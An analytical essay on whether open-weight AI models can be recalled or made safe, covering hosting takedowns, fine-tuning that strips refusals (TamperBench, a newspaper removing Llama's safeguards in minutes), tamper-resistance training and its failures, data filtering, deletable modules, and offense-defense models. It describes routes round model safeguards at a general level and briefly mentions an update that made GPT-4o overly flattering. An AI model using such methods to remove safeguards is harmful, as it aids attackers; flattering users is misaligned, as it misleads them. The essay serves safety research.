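A licence is most effective against people who have something to lose. A large company has an address, a legal department and a reputation, so if it breaks the terms, the developer can threaten to sue and will often get its way. An anonymous fraudster has none of these, and the developer would have to find them before it could threaten to sue.

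A permissive licence gives the developer little to enforce. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which remains in force for the weights already released, according to AEmotion Studio. Meta's position in 2023 was much stronger, because it had given LLaMA only to approved researchers and had never allowed anyone to repost it. That made LLaMA a strong test of whether takedowns can recall a model.

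Even a valid takedown may not last. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who thinks a copyright complaint was mistaken can object, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner has sued. An owner with 403 targets might not want to sue them all. A user could also argue that copyright doesn't protect the weights because no person wrote them.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

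### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can remove a model from its search results and servers in minutes, and most people look for models on a few well-known sites. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in October 2026 the company took down one derivative whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks, but left many similar ones online. The company did not explain why it treated them differently.

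Part of the difficulty is deciding what a model is for. Many derivatives are ordinary models that someone has altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests, which makes them useful to criminals but also to novelists and security researchers. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method of doing this in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. A rule against all such models would be easier to apply, but it would remove many that nobody had used to hurt anyone.

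The number of models is also a problem. Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to identify the ones that break their rules, so they often take a model down after someone complains. In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of offending models, and the company removed only some of them, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A host may also not know who has the right to withdraw a model. During an earlier ownership dispute over a Stable Diffusion model, recorded in *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know what agreements existed between Runway and Stability AI. It marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to comment.

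When a site bans files, a determined community can move them to another. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that in May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. Users organised an archive before the deadline and put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others avoid hosting companies by sharing copies between users. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of open models, shared this way, that "can never be taken down".

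Hosting rules can still reduce harm. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering the altered model to everyone. If hosting sites take altered models down, someone acting on impulse or without technical skill may give up when a first search finds nothing. Takedowns do much less to stop a patient attacker.

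New versions work in a similar way. A better model gives ordinary users a reason to replace the old one even if they have never heard of the flaw, so releasing one can sometimes get people to switch when a warning would not. But the old version still works, and if the new one has stricter safeguards, the most dangerous users have another reason to keep the old one.

Developers could also try to build safeguards that survive modification, or widen access in stages so that testers find more flaws, but either would have to happen before the weights are public.

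### Do old copies really matter?

Copies of a flawed model are harder to track down than vulnerable servers, which weakens the comparison that supporters of open weights can make with Heartbleed. They can point out that vulnerable versions of OpenSSL stayed in use after the flaw was found, and that nobody concluded that publishing the software had been a mistake. But researchers could find the servers that were still leaking data and write to their operators, whereas nobody can scan for a model on a private computer, and a letter to its owner would help only if the owner wanted to stop using it.

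A released model is more like a hacking program than a web server. Attack tools also circulate for years after their authors lose control of them, and society copes by repairing the targets until the old tools stop working. This suggests that an old model should become less dangerous to well-maintained computers, though less reliably than an ordinary hacking tool would, because a capable model can look for new weaknesses. Repairing computers also doesn't help with fraud that exploits a person's trust.

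Closed weights can also leak or be stolen, and a stolen copy is as permanent as a published one, so a company can recall a closed model only if its security has held. A company can reduce the risk of theft, whereas publishing the weights makes the loss of control certain. LLaMA leaked without a break-in, after Meta had begun sharing the files with outsiders. That leak is a stronger argument against giving weights to vetted researchers than against keeping them closed, because a single careless or dishonest recipient can leak them. A developer that wants outside auditors would do better to let them work on its own machines.

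Many users like open-weight models because nobody can change them from outside. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) often argues for running models at home because nobody can take them away, raise their price or "quietly" change them. Hosted models can be withdrawn, as happened to the customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* adds the worry that an authoritarian government with a say over releases might use it to shape how models describe the world.

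Automatic updates can also make a model worse. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o so flattering, and it reached users through the same channel as the later fix. Someone running a downloaded model could have tested the new version first and declined it. Control over the model also matters in emergencies. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried commercial models, but this did not work (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*), so it turned to open models that it could run itself.

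These benefits are real, but as Vonk recognises, they and the danger both arise because developers cannot recall released copies. GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that prompted the article, builds working cyberattacks almost as often as a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, and its users can also rely on keeping it. Developers can only choose which models to release permanently.

The last reply is that old models matter less as better ones appear. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives this some support. Its monthly downloads fell by about 60% in the fifteen months after Runway's page disappeared, if the volunteer's copy is a fair substitute for the original. However, the 2022 model still had more than two million downloads a month. ZXC172, who posted another archive of it, describes it in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as several major upgrades behind but preserved it anyway.

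An attacker who wants the most capable model will move on to a newer one, but if that model is also open-weight, its developer cannot recall it either. Some crimes don't require the latest model. A generator that could produce a convincing abuse image in 2024 can produce the same image today, and the release of newer software does not protect the victim. Old weights can even become more useful as the methods for using them improve. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning, or more steps of reasoning, can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. A model that passed its tests on the day of release may therefore be able to do more a year later, even though the original weights have not changed.

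## Can safeguards be built into the weights?

A developer can't repair the copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so any protection has to be in the weights on release day and still work after strangers have modified them. The usual protection, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, rarely survives modification. Researchers have also tried training models to withstand tampering, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

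### Why refusals come off

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage in which it reads trillions of words. Its developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples to answer helpfully and to decline some requests. Fine-tuning changes what the model says about poisons, but the chemistry it learned in pretraining stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from earlier researchers, who found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Someone who wants the model to comply therefore only has to undo its habit of refusing, which takes far less training than teaching it chemistry.

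*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tried nine kinds of modification on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. An automated grader scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. The team counted a modification only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, one model became very compliant but fell from 59% to 18% on the general test, which would make it a poor assistant for any task, harmful or not.

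For each of the 21 models, at least one modification raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while leaving the model's general ability largely intact.

The study covered a narrower range of models than the number 21 suggests. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes them as among the most popular open-weight models, but none had more than about 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which developers publish before training them to refuse. Five were versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences, and those failed as well. A smaller trial on models with 32 and 70 billion weights found no sign that size protects a model, with scores after modification reaching 0.88 and 0.93. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, called the results "sobering" but also said that open-weight models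 "remain essential to AI research and accountability".

Removing a model's safeguards takes little skill. In May 2026 Financial Times journalists removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's article as reprinted in The Irish Times. Working with the AI safety group Alice, they found that altered models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, responded to requests involving weapons, malware and child exploitation. The developer of the software they used said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

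The journalists showed that the models would answer, but not that the answers would help an attacker. Google responded that the problem affects all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company does not release models it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce the danger enough. Both companies are in effect saying that a model is safe to publish if it can't do much harm even when it complies, so neither reply relies on refusals.

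### What it means to resist

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make removing them laborious. Researchers usually measure that work in training steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare claims about a safeguard's durability to the ratings on safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The researchers want developers of AI safeguards to specify the attacker's tools and time as precisely. Protecting a downloaded model is much harder than protecting a safe. Fifteen minutes is useful in a shop with an alarm because a guard may arrive, but nobody will interrupt someone working on a model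 at home.

### Training against tampering

In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for attack by attacking it during training. They called the method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard that suppressed its knowledge of weapons. The computer then repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning, measured how well the attack had worked, and adjusted the original weights so that similar attacks would work less well. It also tried to preserve the model's other abilities. Formally, the training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

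*λ*₁ · E[*L*₁(*A*(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ · *L*₂(*θ*)

Here *A*(*θ*) is the model after an attack *A*, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. *L*₁ is high when an attack has brought the dangerous knowledge back, and *L*₂ is high when the model has got worse at everything else. The two *λ*s set how much each goal counts.

The researchers tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. They reported that the safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in trials with up to 26 attacks. Another version of the paper, which Qi and colleagues quote, gives the figures as 5,000 steps and 28 attacks.

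Qi and colleagues then tested the models that the TAR team had published. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, and in the best run of each attack the model scored over 60% on the biology questions, close to its score before the safeguard was added. Even without an attack, an earlier TAR model that scored at the level of guessing in the standard test scored above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in an ordinary chat format.

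The most damaging result was that fine-tuning on harmless biology text also restored most of the model's performance on the weapons questions. That text didn't contain the weapons knowledge, so TAR must have made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

The original team had also reported an average over its attacks. For biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations of one method on one dataset, and the defence did well against most of them. An average like that is a suitable measure for a safeguard against accidents, but an attacker can try all 28 attacks and use the one that works.

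Later defences have done little better. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven methods of this kind, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. TAR also reduced general performance. The original team's own TAR model scored 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, partly because it stopped giving answers in the requested format.

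The results were better against a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After some tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records and doesn't notice a few bad examples among them, but it would not stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the limit lower, at "a couple hundred at best".

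### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering keeps a subject out of a model's training data, so an attacker has to train the model on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach at the open research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers began with a list of terms that often appear in texts related to biological weapons. A program searched every training document and flagged any that contained at least two of these terms. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total. The full two-stage procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

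They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers.

The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid another safeguard, had no effect on them. This is what one would expect if the knowledge was absent, and TAR failed the same test.

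O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. One run takes close to ten hours on a chip that rents for about $5 an hour.

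That price excludes the cost of getting suitable text to train on, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the main obstacle. The biology text they used came from a set of research datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make and covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Collecting text on the dangerous knowledge itself could take tens of thousands of dollars and an expert's help, though nobody has measured this well. So filtering probably hinders amateurs much more than it hinders state laboratories.

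However, only one person has to overcome this obstacle. If someone with the right expertise retrains a filtered model and posts the result, everybody else can download it, just as they can already download models without refusals. AI may also make the retraining easier. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once a model can help an attacker with the engineering, tamper resistance depends largely on how much money the attacker has to spend.

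Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as a chatbot learns from words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing the viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80, not counting the cost of obtaining the sequences, which the researchers already had.

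They found that filtering made a bigger difference in larger models and took more resources to undo, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But the largest model they tested had 3 billion weights, and O'Brien's had 6.9 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many as O'Brien's. Larger models also learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this means such models need more thorough filtering.

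There is little evidence on how well data filtering works in commercial models. OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering failed because of the models' scale or because OpenAI did it badly.

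### What an ignorant model can still do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put them to filtered models with and without the relevant summary. The models did well when they had the summary. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

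This weakness may matter less than it seems. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, if a search tool can find the information for the model, it can also find it for the person, so the model adds little. People who know a subject are better at searching for information about it, because they know which terms to use and which results to distrust. Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, although they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would be a poor research assistant for a weapon-maker even with a search engine. It could still help someone who already had the right document and needed it explained.

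Filtering also doesn't work well against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory method, but it can be abusive using ordinary words. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could also make a model too "naive" to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

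### Why hacking is the hardest case

Filtering training data works worst for cyber skill because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Finding Heartbleed required understanding how a program reads memory and noticing that OpenSSL never checked a message's stated length against its actual length. A model can learn to do both from code and textbooks that have nothing to do with attacks. Without that material, it would not be a useful coding assistant.

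The specialised skills used in hacking are also hard to remove, because defenders need them as much as attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) pairs the skills of the two sides. Attackers study a target's systems, while defenders monitor the same systems for weaknesses. Attackers write malware and defenders write security tools, and attackers try to hide inside a network from the defenders searching it. A good explanation of a software flaw can help a model repair the flaw or exploit it.

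Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which may have weakened the model's recall of known attacks. But a model that reasons well about code can still look for new attacks, and a user can paste in a description of an old one. Casper and colleagues list hacking and defensive security among the abilities for which the value of filtering training data is still an open question.

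Even successful filtering would conflict with Zuckerberg's and the industry letter's safety case, that defenders should have models as strong as the attackers'. Removing hacking skill from an open-weight model would take it away from a hospital's security team as well as from an intruder. The conflict is milder for biological weapons, since most hospitals don't need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, although some vaccine researchers might.

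### A part the developer can remove

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could get round this conflict by offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. But training a large model twice is extremely expensive, and a developer that wanted separate controls for biology, hacking and nuclear physics would need many more versions.

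*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents GRAM, a method for producing all the versions from a single training run. GRAM, developed at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training then adjusts mainly the virology module, and sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, so deleting the module removes most of that knowledge.

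The researchers first tried this on two million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics, such as aliens. They gave four of the topics their own modules. When they deleted a topic's module, the model predicted stories on that topic about as badly as a model that had never been trained on any.

They then trained a model with 800 million weights on ordinary text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was similarly hard to restore by fine-tuning. When they used an older method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, fine-tuning restored almost all of it. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, which would take 16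 runs to produce by filtering.

GRAM also handled incomplete labels better than filtering did, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, filtering let unlabelled dangerous text through and the model learned from it. GRAM kept all its modules active for the unlabelled text, and the relevant module still learned the most from it.

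Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects, but the researchers measured how well the model predicted text about it, not whether it could break into a computer. A large model with its cybersecurity module deleted might predict security articles badly and still find flaws in code, using skills from the general weights. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights. Compared with complete models of the same size, larger models lost more when the researchers deleted a module, but they were still better at the deleted subject than smaller models were.

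For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories and security teams. Like a filtered model, the published version could still use the missing information if a user supplied it in a prompt. The developer would also have to guard the deleted modules, since anyone who stole them could put them back. Security teams would have to rely on a closed model for their best tools, a dependence that supporters of open weights want to avoid.

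GRAM's developers have not reported its use in any commercial product. In Anthropic's July 2026 position on open weights, Dario Amodei named this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. In its description of GRAM, Anthropic calls the results preliminary and, on whether the method will be used in its products, says "we're not sure it ever will be".

### How a government institute ranks the options

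The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the available safeguards. Two of the most important, in the researchers' view, are carefully selecting the training data and giving auditors full access to the model. They think less of fine-tuning for tamper resistance, which they say an attacker can undo in minutes with dozens of examples. They see some use in publishing filters alongside the weights to prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users.

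The researchers say their ranking is a best guess, and the institute helped to carry out the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so it was judging its own work. The ranking also came before Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, showed that someone with the right data could undo filtering with little effort. Their result doesn't clearly change the order, because fine-tuning for tamper resistance takes even less effort to undo, but it does make the audits more important. In a full-access audit, testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see what it can then do, so that the developer can decide whether to publish it.

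### What many eyes contribute

Open research produced much of this progress. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* criticises earlier work for adapting safeguards that companies had designed for closed models, and argues for starting with the needs of people who build and use open ones. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code so that others could study them, but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

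Outsiders were just as useful in finding what didn't work. Qi and colleagues could test TAR because its developers had published the protected models, and Hossain and colleagues released their testing tools for use on future defences. A company that had used TAR only on its own closed model might have gone on believing the original results. This is good evidence that the many-eyes claim holds for research on safeguards.

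The claim is weaker for repair. Developers have to filter data before pretraining and build in modules during it, so neither method can be added to a finished model. Making a filtered Llama 3.3 would require training a new model from scratch. When someone finds a weakness in a published safeguard, attackers can exploit it that day, but the developer can fix it only in the next release.

How much the next release improves depends on whether companies adopt the research and let others check the results. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the effect. Outsiders cannot start to measure how well a company's filter worked until the weights are public, unless the company invites them to test the model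 earlier.

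## Would equal access favour defenders?

When safeguards come off easily and old copies stay in use, an open release is safe only if other people can withstand what attackers do with the model. Zuckerberg claims that they can, based on a balance of power. He argues that when everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep attackers in check because they have more computing power to run the models. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, he expects defenders to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models".

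More computing power does help. An institution with a thousand times as many chips as a criminal can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work for longer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, think this could give large defenders an advantage even when their models are hardly better than anyone else's. But the institutions win only if four further conditions hold:

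- Computing power decides the contest, and surprise, luck or access to a laboratory matters much less.
- Defenders act before the attack does its damage.
- The defence reaches everyone who is exposed.
- Society can survive an attacker's occasional success.

Zuckerberg also assumes that the large institutions are the defenders. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told TIME in July 2024 that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

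Large institutions also have the least need for open weights, because they can train a model or pay for access to one. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication makes the most difference to people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and note that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. Open release therefore helps small defenders and small attackers most. Even if governments can outspend every criminal, it matters which of these two groups gains more.

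### When more effort helps the attacker

Critics of open weights often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI said this in reply to Zuckerberg in 2024, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about hacking. The claim is true of some contests and at some stages, and *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) works out when it applies.

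They asked what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their efforts together. Publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws has roughly this effect, since everyone can suddenly search more code. In their simplest case, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds *D* and fixes them all. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

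*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

where neither *A* nor *D* can be more than *N*. For a system with 100 flaws and two sides that make equal efforts, this gives:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker more to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort leaves the attacker with fewer to use, because the defender has already fixed so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Anderson's calculation, in which openness helps both sides equally, has no such turning point because it assumes a system that never runs out of bugs.

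Putting in far more effort than the attacker gives a defender little protection in the early stage. When the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who finds only two can expect one of them to work, so the defender is still open to attack despite making 25 times the effort. When the defender has found 99, the attacker would have to find all 100 to expect one that works. The larger institution's advantage is therefore most valuable when it has found nearly all the flaws.

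The calculation assumes that no new flaws appear, that each side finds flaws at a steady rate, and that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't change the basic pattern. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. This suggests an argument for open weights that Zuckerberg doesn't make. A defender can run the attacker's own model on their code and will probably find many of the flaws that the attacker would. The advantage is smaller if the attacker has fine-tuned the model or is more skilled at using it.

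The more serious complication is that programmers keep introducing new flaws as they write code. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run clearly favours defence if tools can find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers add them. Zuckerberg similarly writes that wide access will "definitively" make systems more secure once AI lets people verify that most of the world's code is secure. He may well be right about the end state, but he doesn't say what happens to systems during the earlier stage, when extra effort on both sides helps the attacker.

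Some conflicts never reach the later stage, because the pattern depends on a defender who can completely block any single route of attack and can eventually block them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the attack gets through. An attack with 10 missiles lands 2.5 on average, and one with 100 lands 25, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. The ship can't fire an unlimited number of interceptors because they would get in each other's way.

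### A system with 100 bugs

Suppose that a program has 100 exploitable bugs, and that an attacker finds each bug left unfixed with probability 0.3. These numbers are only for illustration. If *m* bugs remain, the attacker finds at least one with probability

1 − 0.7^*m*

If defenders fix 95 of 100 bugs, the attacker's chance of success falls only from near certainty to 0.83. Fixing another four lowers it much further, to 0.3.

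A better model for everyone might raise the number of bugs repaired from 95 to 99, but it would also make the attacker better at finding those that remain. With one bug left, the attacker's chance of success is the chance of finding that bug. Defenders therefore benefit as long as the better model doesn't raise that chance from 0.3 to more than 0.83.

Real attacks differ in several ways, some of which make the defender's position worse. If ten attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds the last bug is 0.97. A repair also protects users only after they install it, so a company that has installed none of the 99 repairs still has all 100 bugs.

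Other differences help the defender. An attack may require several bugs, so finding one is not always enough. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. Defenders may also catch an intruder who has got in. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This helps organisations that have someone monitoring their networks, though it may not last as models improve.

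### Spam and fake accounts

Zuckerberg's own example, Meta's use of AI against spam and fake accounts on its social networks, meets all four conditions fairly well. Meta can check posts and accounts automatically, so computing power matters a great deal. A change on its servers protects every user at once, with nothing for them to install. If some spam gets through, it usually does little lasting harm, and Meta can use it to improve its filters.

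However, this success doesn't depend on anyone publishing weights. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are probably the most likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves. A published model therefore adds little to what they already have, and helps a spammer without a research department much more.

Part of the defender's advantage may come from secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When the researchers used their detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A spammer with a copy of Meta's detector could likewise remove the posts it recognised and publish only the rest.

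### Companies that patch late

Software security meets the conditions for some organisations and not for others. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached the public. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "leading-edge" for companies like this, which take the risk seriously and can change their defences quickly. Most companies are unlike Google. The paper's "trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

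This neglect has been less foolish than it looks. Skilled attackers are scarce, many can earn a good living legally, and the police catch some of the others. Vulnerable companies have far outnumbered the people able to attack them, so a small firm could reasonably expect criminals to leave it alone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by doing work that used to need a trained person. Once an attack costs very little, firms that were not worth attacking become profitable targets, and attackers can also exploit new flaws sooner after they come to light. Companies typically increase their security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

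Murphy and Stone mainly object that arguments like Garfinkel and Dafoe's assume defenders will invest, and will do so in time. Downloading an open-weight model won't give a firm the staff to run it or a reason to care. Such firms do benefit, without any effort of their own, when Apple repairs the software on phones they use or Google secures cloud servers they rely on. But many firms also rely on software of their own, which nobody else will repair.

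There is evidence that AI doesn't automatically favour attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes live contests in which AI agents broke into opponents' machines and defended their own, with points for keeping services running. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed available, they found no statistically significant difference between the success of attack and defence. That doesn't prove the two sides were equal. The contests are a fair test of skill, but every defender is ready when they start, while a real hospital may take months to install a fix that someone else has already written.

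### Amodei's reply, and the case of biology

On July 27, 2026, three days after the industry letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a reply. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese ones. He argues that such a ban would protect firms like his from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejects the letter's claims, as he reads it, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

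The letter Nvidia published is more cautious than this suggests, since its signatories say only that openness "may be" important to safety. The TAR experiments suggest that both sides are partly right about safeguards, because publishing a protected model lets outsiders test it but also lets anyone retrain it. The two sides mainly disagree about which dangers are exceptions to the rule that access helps defenders.

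Amodei's example, biology, puts all four conditions in doubt. He worries that capable models could let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A model might help design a vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. Extra computing power does little to shorten those steps, and a virus that spreads from person to person can kill a great many people before they are complete.

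A better model than the attacker's may not help defenders even to design a cure. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein-prediction model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent made with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. That is only one study, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

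Attackers face slow physical steps too. Murphy and Stone point out that making a new biological weapon requires a laboratory, whereas someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Whether Amodei's fear is justified therefore depends on how far models can replace laboratory skill and how easily people can get the materials. Governments can restrict those materials and prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of masks. These measures may be the best answer to the danger, but they don't depend on the public having the same models as attackers, so they do little to support the balance-of-power claim.

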